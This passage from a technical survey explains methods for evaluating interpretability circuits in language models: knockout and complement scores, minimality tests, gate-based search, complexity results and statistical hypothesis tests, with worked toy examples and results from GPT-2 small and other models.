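and report $D(C) = |r(M) - r(C)|$, where lower is better. A circuit whose logit difference is too low by the same amount before and after the knockout gets a perfect score of 0. With the three name movers as $K$, $D$ was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the top eight heads from their own ranking to the circuit without backups gave 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

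But an empty circuit can get a good $D$. It doesn't react to any knockout, so its $D$ is equal to $r(M)$. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, the model's logit difference fell by 0.28, so if the drop is similar under the ablation they use for $D$, an empty circuit would score about 0.28, slightly better than the documented one. In the toy model, the circuit with only A reacts to losing A exactly as the full model does, so it gets a perfect $D$ despite doing half the task. $D$ is therefore only informative alongside faithfulness. A low $D$ also doesn't guarantee that the circuit has the right heads. Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the name movers were gone gave the lowest $D$, 0.18, but knocking out those heads changed the model quite differently from knocking out the documented backups.

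The test only removes components, but it can still show that a circuit is missing one. In the toy model, the circuit with A and B1 scores 0.5, which means that something outside the circuit can replace B1. The score doesn't identify B2, but a researcher can add candidates one at a time and recompute the score, which falls to 0 when B2 is added.

A more serious limitation is that $K$ contains only nodes from the circuit. The 13-head IOI circuit leaves out the negative name movers, so the test never checks whether the circuit predicts the effect of knocking them out of the model.

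Niels and Iván also find it strange that removing a node can make a circuit complete. In another of their toy models, one node does the task and two others always cancel each other out. A circuit with the first node and only one of the other two fails the test, and removing the uncancelled node fixes it. However, that circuit was incomplete, because it left out the node that does the cancelling. Adding the missing node would also fix the circuit, and the score doesn't show which repair describes the model better.

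Cutting the IOI circuit from 26 heads to 13 improves its score when nothing is knocked out, but the smaller circuit matches the model less well under random and class knockouts. A researcher who deletes heads to improve the score should therefore repeat the knockouts after each deletion.

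## Measuring what remains when the circuit is removed

Since nobody can test every possible knockout, most recent papers run only one. They ablate the whole circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and report how much performance remains. A score near 0 is good because it means the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

### The complement score

Marks and colleagues use the formula for normalized faithfulness but put in the complement $M \setminus C$, which is everything outside the circuit:

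$$f(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

It is easy to confuse with faithfulness, since both scores come from splitting the model into the same two parts.

| Score | What the researcher ablates | What keeps running | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | everything outside the circuit | the circuit | 1 |
| Complement score | the circuit | everything outside the circuit | 0 |

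Many papers confusingly call the complement score "completeness", even though a lower score is better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* says in one section that completeness should be low and in another that its best edge circuits have "high completeness", apparently meaning a good score both times. Its appendix also uses the word for an unrelated property of attribution methods, that the importance scores of a function's inputs add up to the function's output. Readers can check which way a reported score runs by working out two extreme cases. The complement score is 0 if the circuit is the whole model and 1 if the circuit is empty.

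Dividing the incompleteness score for $K = C$ by the gap between the empty circuit and the model gives the absolute value of the complement score. The sign matters because a negative complement score means that the rest of the model does worse than the empty circuit, so lower scores are better only down to 0.

Faithfulness and the complement score don't have to add up to 1. In the earlier model with heads P, Q and R, the circuit runs from the input to P to R to the logits, and its faithfulness is 0.22. To get the complement score, we corrupt those three edges and leave the other four alone. P then outputs its corrupted 2, Q outputs its clean 2, and the logits receive R's corrupted output of 1. The logit difference is 5, and the complement score is (5 − 3)/(12 − 3) = 0.22.

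The two scores leave 56% of the performance unaccounted for. Most of that comes from the path from the input to P and then directly to the logits. Its first edge is in the circuit and its second is not, so each test cuts one of them. The rest comes from the path through Q and R, which both tests cut for the same reason.

### Results for features and neurons

Marks and colleagues applied both scores to Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have". They compared circuits made of sparse autoencoder features with circuits made of neurons. The feature circuits could also include error terms, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They scored only layer 2 onwards, because early components mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences contained new words.

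Circuits of fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half. In the complement test, ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term left in place, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds. Keeping the error terms makes this a harder test, since the model could have been doing part of the task with information that the features don't express.

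The neuron-basis paper (2026) argues that this comparison was unfair to neurons. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of the vectors that the model's components pass along. The newer paper instead uses the units inside the MLP layer, measured before the layer compresses them into its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, on the same kinds of sentences, circuits made of these units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output.

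It also changed how it ranked neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the clean activation. The replacement, RelP, needs a single backward pass through a version of the model with its nonlinear operations made linear. RelP is used only to choose the neurons, and scoring uses the original model. With 300 sentence pairs per task for discovery and 40 held-out pairs for scoring, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to a faithfulness of 1 and a complement score of 0.

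Those 200 neurons explain only part of what the model does on these sentences. The graph in this comparison contains only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running in every test, including the one for the empty circuit. The two scores therefore cover only the performance that depends on MLP neurons. Circuits were also much less compact when the paper tested connections as well as neurons. It started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, and the best method needed about 100,000 edges between them to exceed 80% faithfulness.

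### Task accuracy without the circuit

The complement score can also use task accuracy. Yu and colleagues (2024) used this version instead of knocking out random subsets, and they credit the idea to De Cao and colleagues (2022) and Bayazit and colleagues (2023).

The published version of that work, by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, builds the test into the search. A "sheaf" is their term for a set of edges and individual weights that can do a task with everything else set to zero. Their method, DiscoGP, trains on/off masks for the edges and weights. One part of its training loss rewards the sheaf for giving the model's answers and another rewards it for being small. The third part looks at the model without the sheaf:

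$$L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \ln p_{M\setminus C}(y_k \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the possible answers (here $K$ is a number, not a knocked-out set). The loss is lowest when the complement gives every answer the same probability. With two answers, that minimum is ln 2, or 0.69 per prompt. A complement that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 1.52, and so does one that gives it 0.05.

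The target for accuracy is therefore chance, not zero. On IOI, with two candidate names, chance is 50%. On PARAREL, where the model completes facts such as "The capital city of Canada is", there are many possible answers and chance is close to 0. The 2024 version reports a complement accuracy of 21% on subject and pronoun agreement for a version of DiscoGP that prunes only edges, and says that removing its circuits leaves the model at random levels. But if there are two options, a complement with 21% accuracy picks the wrong one on 79% of the prompts. Either the remaining components still respond to the grammar or the test set favours one answer.

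Yu and colleagues compare five methods in the published version. Here are the accuracies, in percent, on two of their tasks.

| Method | IOI: circuit | IOI: complement | PARAREL: circuit | PARAREL: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6 | 50.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| EAP | 58.3 | 55.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Edge Pruning (trains a mask over edges) | 100 | 49.9 | 90.4 | 0.7 |
| Weight pruning (trains a mask over weights) | 98.4 | 57.5 | 91.8 | 0.8 |
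| DiscoGP | 100 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 0.6 |

The methods' scores differ sharply in the circuit columns but barely in the complement columns. ACDC's circuit for IOI performs no better than guessing, yet removing it leaves the model at chance, as removing DiscoGP's sheaf does. The abstract of the 2024 version claims that the model "still retains adequate performance" after removing circuits found by existing methods. That version reports the same ACDC numbers for IOI, which don't support the claim.

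Zeroing the circuit probably lowers these complement accuracies more than a gentler ablation would. Yu and colleagues prefer zero ablation because patched edges can still carry information about the task. In their 2024 measurements on IOI, the clean and corrupted signals along an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) under counterfactual patching, against 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. This similarity doesn't show that the answer survives patching, though. The two IOI prompts differ in one name, so the part of the signal that identifies the answer may be small, and patching may replace exactly that part. Zero ablation also removes the rest of the signal, so the model may fail because it has lost something it needs for any sentence.

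### Circuits that contain one of two branches

Suppose a behaviour depends on two branches whose results combine at a point that neither test ablates. The full model scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0. A researcher claims that the circuit contains only the first branch, so the complement is the second branch.

| How the branches combine | Faithfulness | Complement score |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the behaviour needs both | 0 | 0 |
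| OR: either is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Sum: each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any of these, with both branches in the circuit | 1 | 0 |

Faithfulness detects the missing half of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, and the complement score does the reverse. A circuit that contains only one branch of an AND gate gets a perfect complement score of 0 because removing that branch is enough to stop the behaviour, even though the circuit cannot produce the behaviour by itself.

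When a circuit omits part of a sum, both scores detect it, and the complement score adds no information. If the circuit's branch contributes a share $a$, faithfulness is $a$ and the complement score is $1 - a$, so they total 1. A total well above 1 suggests that the circuit and its complement can replace each other. A total well below 1 suggests that the split separated parts that depend on each other, as in the three-headed model, where the total was 0.44. The total is only a reason to look further, because components that work against the answer can distort it, and an AND split and an OR split in the same model can cancel.

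### Recovering AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues use these three cases to build a theory of what circuit searches find. An edge runs from a sender node to a receiver node. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its senders are. In an OR gate, it is active if at least one sender is. In an ADDER gate, the receiver is the sum of its senders' contributions. Chen and colleagues argue that any circuit can be described as a combination of these gates.

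As the OR gate showed earlier, the direction of the search determines what it can recover. A noising search, which corrupts edges in a clean run, loses some or all of an OR gate's inputs, while a denoising search, which restores edges in a corrupted run, finds them all. For an AND gate the results are reversed. Corrupting any one input turns the receiver off, so noising finds every input, whereas restoring one input does nothing. Both directions find the inputs of an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and sort the edges by where they turn up:

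- AND edges appear only in the noising circuit.
- OR edges appear only in the denoising circuit.
- ADDER edges appear in both.

For methods that optimize a circuit directly, they add the two objectives. Let $p_C(x, \tilde{x})$ be the output when the circuit's edges carry activations from prompt $x$ and all other edges carry activations from prompt $\tilde{x}$. With $x$ as the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ as the corrupted one and $D$ as a distance between outputs, the search minimizes

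$$D\big(p_M(x) \,\|\, p_C(x, \tilde{x})\big) + D\big(p_M(\tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_C(\tilde{x}, x)\big)$$

for a fixed number of edges. The first term asks for faithfulness. In the second term, the circuit is corrupted, everything else is clean, and the output should look as if the whole prompt were corrupted. That is nearly the condition for a complement score of 0. (It isn't quite the same computation, because the two patching directions aren't equivalent.)

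To check the labels, they took circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, removed one or two random edges into the same receiver, and measured how much the KL divergence of the output rose, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. The results matched the definitions of all three gates. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

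The next experiment compared noising circuits with combined ones for ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit hurt the model noticeably more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges. The difference was largest for EAP, which finds no OR edges when it only uses noising. The second term of the objective is very close to the complement score, so the method was partly optimized to produce this improvement.

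If a search keeps one arbitrary input of each OR gate, repeated searches should keep different ones. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. On IOI with 1,000 edges, pairs of noising circuits differed by 21.8 more edges than pairs of combined circuits for ACDC, 4.7 more for EAP and 89.6 more for Edge Pruning. With 5,000 edges, the figures were 127, 14.5 and 509.5. At that size, the effect is modest for ACDC, at about 2.5% of the circuit, and about 10% for Edge Pruning.

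The gate labels are less reliable than these numbers. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some of its extra ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues keep the two about the same size. Even then, an edge that one search barely includes and the other leaves out gets the wrong label. The share of each gate also depends on the search method. ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of the three, while mask training finds mostly ADDER edges, so these proportions can't all be right for GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is largely theoretical, since faithfulness doesn't improve.

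### Low scores from a few essential edges

The main objection to the complement score is that a circuit can score well by containing a bottleneck. Chen and colleagues' own toy model is an example. A1 and A2 feed an AND gate B1, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate B2, and C adds B1 and B2 and sends the sum to the output. They conclude that the smallest set with the best possible complement score contains all the OR edges, all the ADDER edges and one of the AND edges, five of the six in total. But removing only the two edges into C stops any signal from reaching the output. They miss this because they assume, for convenience, that every receiver is connected directly to the output.

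In the three-headed model, a circuit can also have a perfect complement score without being faithful. A circuit with only the edges from the input to P and from the input to Q has a complement score of 0, because all three heads then produce their corrupted outputs. Its faithfulness is also 0, since nothing it contains reaches the logits. Deleting nodes without outgoing edges, as Hanna and colleagues do, would remove this circuit entirely. If we add the edges from P and Q to R and from R to the logits, the circuit survives the deletion and keeps its perfect complement score, but its faithfulness is only 0.33.

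Trained models give similar results. ACDC's circuit for IOI in the table above can't do the task, and neither can the model without it. In Pythia-70M, ablating a few features destroyed the behaviour, but recovering most of it required many more features. The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand has a faithfulness of 0.21, but its complement score is presumably still close to 0.

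Some circuits do fail this test, so the objection is too strong if it claims that any circuit will pass. Removing a small random set of components usually does little, and the neuron circuits in Pythia-70M had to contain hundreds of neurons before the model failed without them. Some discovered circuits also score poorly. On a task where GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural pronouns, ACDC's circuit was right on 81.0% of prompts, and the model without that circuit was still right on 67.0%. Something outside the circuit can evidently do part of the task, but the score doesn't show whether it does so in the intact model or only acts as a backup when the circuit is removed.

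Another reply is that researchers report the complement score together with faithfulness, which exposes bottleneck circuits like ACDC's. This works for the cases above. The neuron-basis paper goes further and defines a perfect circuit as one with a faithfulness of 1 and a complement score of 0, which is too generous. In the toy model, a circuit with every edge except the one from A4 to B2 meets this definition even though it is missing half of the OR gate. Its faithfulness is 1 because A3 is enough to activate B2. Its complement score is 0 because ablating the circuit cuts the edge from B2 to C, so A4 can't affect the output.

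The same could happen in GPT-2 small. The duplicate token heads and the induction heads both signal that a name repeats, and the S-inhibition heads pass the signal on. A circuit with the S-inhibition heads but without the induction heads would probably still have a low complement score, because ablating it would remove the heads that pass on the induction heads' signal. Knocking out the duplicate token heads in both the circuit and the model could reveal the omission, since only the model would still have the induction heads' signal. This knockout test does reveal the omission in the toy model, where cutting the edge from A3 to B2 halves the circuit's output but leaves the full model's unchanged.

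## Testing minimality and finding redundant components

The knockout and complement tests check for components missing from a circuit, while minimality concerns components in the circuit that the behaviour doesn't need.

### The minimality score

To test a node $v$, Wang and colleagues first remove some other set of nodes $K$ from the circuit and then remove $v$ as well. The minimality score is the change that removing $v$ makes to the average logit difference:

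$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

A circuit is minimal if every node $v$ has at least one set $K$, drawn from the other nodes of the circuit, that gives it a high score. (The paper's main text prints the formula with an error. The caption of its results figure has the version above.)

The set $K$ keeps the minimality test from rejecting redundant nodes that the model uses. In the OR model from the completeness test, either route alone produces the full logit difference of 4. Suppose the circuit contains both routes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and $v$ is a node in $C_1$.

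| $K$ | Circuit without $K$ | Circuit without $K$ and $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $C_2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Removing $v \in C_1$ alone has little effect because $C_2$ can still perform the task. After removing $K = C_2$, removing $v$ breaks the only remaining route. Testing a node in $C_2$ requires $K = C_1$ instead, so no single $K$ works for every node in the circuit.

### The 26 IOI heads

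For most heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues took $K$ from the head's own class, and for the others they looked for a set that worked better. Their appendix lists $K$ and both logit differences for every head. This table groups the results and gives the size of the change in logits.

| Heads tested | $K$ | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | the name movers already removed | 0.20 to 0.36 |
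| 2 negative name movers | the other negative name mover | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | the other three | 0.19 to 0.77 |
| 2 induction heads | the other three | 0.49 to 1.15 |
| 2 induction heads | both negative name movers | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| 3 duplicate token heads | the other two | 0.45 to 1.30 |
| 2 previous token heads | the other one | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| 6 backup name movers | the name movers and the backups already removed | 0.12 to 0.42 |
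| 2 backup name movers | all name movers and negative name movers | 0.04 |

Every head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's value of 3.56. Wang and colleagues conclude that the nodes they interpreted are all relevant, but that some heads contribute little.

The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the change. After the first two name movers are gone, removing the third raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so that head passes the test even though the circuit does better without it at that point.

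### Whether 1% is enough

The two weakest backups lower the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. That is about 9% of what remains after the knockouts, but 0.04 is small compared with the variation between Wang and colleagues' experiments. When they tested the first name mover, $K$ was empty, so the starting value should be the logit difference of the whole circuit. It is 2.62 in this experiment, while the faithfulness test implies 3.10. That gap is twelve times the effect of the weakest backups, and different reference prompts for the mean ablation might explain it. There should be less noise between two knockouts measured on the same prompts than between two separate experiments, but without error bars we can't tell whether the 0.04 change is more than noise.

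A threshold also needs a comparison with heads outside the circuit. GPT-2 small has 118 of these, and a researcher could add each one to the circuit in turn and compute its score in the same way. If many of them also reached 1%, the result for the weakest backups would mean little. The minimality hypothesis test, described in the next section, makes this kind of comparison.

Choosing $K$ separately for each head makes the test easier to pass. Each of the 26 heads has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets, and needs only one that gives a high score. Suppose removing a head with no real role shifts the logit difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02 for each $K$. Over 50 choices of $K$, the largest shift would typically be about 0.05, more than the scores of the two weakest backup heads.

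For 14 of the 26 heads, the removed nodes are exactly the head's class, a rule anyone could have fixed in advance. The other 12 are harder to judge because readers don't know how many sets the researchers tried. One could fix the rule for choosing $K$ beforehand and apply it to every head, or choose $K$ on one set of prompts and measure the score on another.

The minimality test is easy to pass, so a failure is informative. A node fails the full test only if removing it makes little difference no matter which other nodes are knocked out, so there is little reason to keep it in the circuit.

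### Nodes that cancel each other

A circuit can have a high minimality score for every node and still contain nodes it doesn't need. In one of Niels and Iván's toy models, node A does the whole task, a second node always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The output node sums all three. The metric $F$ is 1 if the sum is right and 0 otherwise, and ablation sets a node's output to zero.

| Nodes kept | $F$ |
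|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| A | 1 |

Removing any one of the three nodes lowers $F$ from 1 to 0, so each gets the highest possible score with an empty $K$. But removing −1 and +1 together changes nothing, and A alone is faithful and complete. Niels and Iván conclude that the test should cover every subset of the circuit, because testing single nodes can't detect a group that can only be removed as a whole. If −1 and +1 also added a little noise, all three nodes would still pass, and A alone would be the more faithful circuit.

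The example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace −1 with its average, which is also −1, so neither constant node would pass. To cause the same problem under mean ablation, the two nodes would have to vary from prompt to prompt and still cancel each other, like two heads that write the same vector with opposite signs.

Similarly, all 26 heads in the IOI circuit pass the test, but removing 13 of them together leaves the naïve circuit, which is more faithful than the full circuit. The 13 heads can therefore be removed as a group if the circuit only has to be faithful, but not if it also has to match the model under knockouts.

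### What "minimal" can mean

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines minimality relative to a yes-or-no condition for faithfulness, such as "the KL divergence from the model is below a threshold". It distinguishes four strengths of minimality, the weakest of which comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025).

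Their toy network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes whose outputs it combines by XOR. Node $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$, nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The XOR of any value with itself is 0, so the two matching pairs cancel and the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

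| Term | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its components breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | the network contains no smaller faithful circuit | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ has the same flaw as the circuit with A, −1 and +1. Each node is individually necessary, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together. Nothing can be removed from the circuit $v_2, v_4$, since computing $x_2 = x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$ requires both nodes. But the smallest faithful circuit has only one node, which is not in $v_2, v_4$.

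Wang and colleagues' criterion doesn't fit on this scale because it allows $K$ to be non-empty. In the OR model, the circuit with both routes passes their test, but it isn't even quasi-minimal if faithfulness is the only condition, because removing any one node leaves the other route working. Pruning it until it is minimal in the sense of Hadad and colleagues would delete a whole route. To keep both routes, a researcher can require the circuit to match the model after every knockout. The circuit with both routes is then subset-minimal.

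### Splitting and merging nodes

The test result also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Niels and Iván merge the nodes −1 and +1 into one node, O, which always outputs 0. The computation is the same, but O has a score of 0 for every $K$, so the circuit with A and O isn't minimal. Splitting O back into its two parts makes the circuit pass. The finer graph hides the unnecessary parts here, although one would expect it to expose more of them.

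They also add a node, Σ, that sums −1 and +1 before the result reaches the output. They argue that Σ fails the test because removing it takes away the cancelling pair and leaves the output unchanged. The post calls the circuit minimal here, apparently by mistake. But their argument considers only an empty $K$. If $K$ contains the +1 node, nothing cancels −1, so $F$ is 0. Removing Σ as well raises $F$ to 1, which gives Σ the highest possible score. All four nodes therefore pass under the formula, even though three are unnecessary.

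A minimality claim therefore applies only to the graph on which the researcher tested it. Wang and colleagues scored whole heads, and a head that passes may still have connections or token positions that the task doesn't need.

### Circuit size as a substitute

Work on automated discovery usually measures circuit size instead of running the minimality test. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) counts a circuit's edges to judge whether it contains irrelevant neurons, on the grounds that a smaller graph is easier to interpret. Khadka calls the number of edges "minimality".

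Comparing the sizes of equally faithful circuits can show that one is larger than necessary. Khadka compared circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small with a KL-based faithfulness of at least 0.90. ACDC found one with 211 edges, while a greedy search over precomputed importance estimates needed 1,000 to 1,500, so the greedy search's circuits were not the smallest possible.

The count doesn't show whether a circuit has removable parts, though. In the XOR network, the circuit $v_2, v_4$ is larger than $v_1$ but has no unnecessary part. Two circuits of 200 edges could have the same faithfulness even if one needs all its edges and the other needs only 20. ACDC's count of 211 edges doesn't show that all of them are necessary either, since the effects of a group of them might cancel out.

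Deleting a group of edges from the circuit gives more direct evidence of whether the circuit needs them. Khadka's search method is a trained policy that removes edges step by step. In each circuit it found, 30% to 50% of the edges were ones that a ranking by estimated importance would have dropped. Deleting these edges together lowered faithfulness on nine of ten tasks, so those nine circuits needed at least some of them. On the tenth, a simple syllogism task, the circuit evidently contained a large removable group. After further training on that task, the policy's circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290, while its faithfulness rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

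### Removing dead components

Researchers can find some redundant components without running the model, by looking for nodes in the graph that have no incoming or outgoing edges. Hanna and colleagues delete these nodes before scoring.

In the three-headed model from earlier, adding an edge from Q to R increases the circuit from three edges to four. But Q has no incoming edge in the circuit, so it still sends R its corrupted output of 0, and faithfulness stays at 0.22. Dead edges like this one have a minimality score of 0 for every $K$, because removing more of the circuit can't reconnect them.

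Deleting a head without incoming edges leaves the score exactly unchanged under counterfactual patching from a single corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, it can change the score slightly, because a head that receives the average of each input doesn't generally produce its average output. Researchers should therefore prune these heads before they compute the score and count the edges.

This step can't find cancelling pairs, because both members of the pair are connected to the output.

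### How hard minimal circuits are to find

Adolfi and colleagues study multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of feed-forward layers, and treat single neurons as components. Their basic problem is to find a circuit within a given size limit that reproduces the network's output on one input when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. It remains NP-complete if the circuit must also be subset-minimal. The basic problem becomes harder still if the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs.

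Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. If we remove all the components one by one in a fixed order, the network starts out faithful and ends up unfaithful, so at some point it stops being faithful when a single component is removed. A binary search finds such a point in about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. Quasi-minimality is a weak guarantee, since it requires only one component in the circuit to be necessary.

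Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains ACDC's mixed record. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unnecessary components.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the evidence so far points against it. The proofs apply most directly to neuron-level searches, including those inside a transformer's MLP layers, and less directly to a search over 144 attention heads with an approximate threshold.

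Because exact search is infeasible, some methods offer statistical guarantees instead. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for the smallest set of attention heads such that any $K$ of them, added back to a model that lacks the whole set, restore a chosen share of its performance. They set $K$ to 10 and the share to 25%. Any set of ten heads meets this definition, because adding all ten back restores the full model. The definition is therefore useful only with their further requirement that the model performs badly without the set.

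They apply the method to Gemma-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on grammar and arithmetic tasks. Their algorithm repeatedly samples groups of heads and discards those that restore too little performance. They prove a bound on the expected number of discardable groups the algorithm misses, and this bound shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. The proof assumes that a group becomes discardable once it has too many low-impact heads, and it doesn't show that the final set is the smallest.

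### Circuits with provable minimality

Hadad and colleagues prove which kind of minimality different search algorithms reach. A standard greedy search goes through the components once and removes each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. Repeating this until no single removal succeeds gives a locally minimal circuit, but the compute required grows with the square of the number of components. The search can still miss components that are removable only together, as it would with A, −1 and +1, where removing any one component breaks the circuit.

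A single greedy pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search keeps a component only if removing it would make the current circuit unfaithful. Later steps only remove components, so removing that component from the final circuit, alone or with others, leaves part of a circuit that was already unfaithful. Under monotonicity, that part is unfaithful too.

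Ordinary faithfulness thresholds don't have this property. In the earlier example with opposing components, the circuit scored 1.25 with one component and 0.50 with two, so adding the second took it below an 85% threshold.

Hadad and colleagues strengthen the condition to make it monotonic. The circuit must stay close to the model for every input in a continuous region, and also for every activation that the rest of the network can produce on inputs from a region at least as large. A component added to the circuit can then only take values that the condition already covers. The proof also requires that some single input can produce any combination of activations from different inputs. A cancelling pair whose outputs vary with the input violates this requirement, because no single input gives the first node its value on one prompt and the second node its value on another. The theorem therefore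 doesn't cover the kind of network in which greedy search most obviously fails.

One method finds the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are sets of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one member of each set. Suppose a task needs component c and either a or b. The blocking sets are then {c} and {a, b}, and a smallest circuit contains one member of each, such as c and a. If the method has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest set that includes a member of each is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. A faithful circuit of that size is provably as small as possible.

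They tested these methods on small image classifiers, using software that can prove statements about a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The components were neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other three datasets. When they searched for blocking sets of up to three components, no circuit was smaller than the bound, and in some runs the greedy circuit was exactly that size.

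They also ran the same greedy search while checking faithfulness only on sampled inputs, and compared the resulting circuits with the certified ones. The sampling-based circuits were slightly smaller on all four datasets, averaging 12.6 neurons on the digits compared with 15.8 for the certified circuits. However, they stayed faithful across the surrounding region of inputs in only 10% to 47% of cases, compared with 100% for the certified circuits.

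Certification took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit in this comparison, while sampling took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models, and they did not test a language model.

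## Statistical tests against random circuits

Hadad and colleagues could prove that a circuit is minimal only for small image classifiers. Language model researchers have to rely on statistical evidence. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into five hypothesis tests.

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement treated as true until the data make it implausible. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, but a rejection can count for or against the circuit.

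| Test | Null hypothesis | A rejection counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often | against the circuit |
| Independence | the complement's scores are unrelated to the model's | against the circuit |
| Minimality | a given edge matters more than 90% of randomly added edges | against the circuit |
| Sufficiency | the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | for the circuit |
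| Partial necessity | removing the circuit does more damage than at most 90% of random removals | for the circuit |

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence or minimality test when the data do not contradict the claim being tested, so passing is easier with a small dataset. It passes the other two tests only when the data provide evidence for the claim.

### Equivalence and independence

Let $s$ be the score on one prompt, such as the logit difference, and let $\Delta = s(C) - s(M)$ be the circuit's lead over the model. The null hypothesis for equivalence is

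$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon.$$

Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the circuit should beat the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half, and the p-value comes from a binomial distribution with a win rate of 60%.

On IOI, the circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts. At about that rate, a circuit would fail the test with 100 prompts (24 wins, p < 0.001) but pass with 20 (5 wins, p = 0.13).

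The test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that misses by 3 logits, above or below at random, passes. The formula would also reject a circuit identical to the model, because it never outperforms the model. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem with their synthetic circuits and left those circuits out of the calculation.

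The independence test compares the full model's score on each prompt with its score when the circuit is ablated. If the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task, the two scores should be independent. Shi and colleagues measure their dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships. They then shuffle the full model's scores across prompts many times and recompute the HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real pairing.

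This condition differs from a complement score near 0. A complement can perform badly and still fail the test if its small remaining preferences rise and fall with the model's, or do the task well and pass if its scores vary for unrelated reasons. Researchers who report this test should therefore also report the complement score.

### The minimality test step by step

Wang and colleagues accepted any head that changed the logit difference by at least 1%, without checking what an irrelevant head would score. Shi and colleagues build that comparison for edges:

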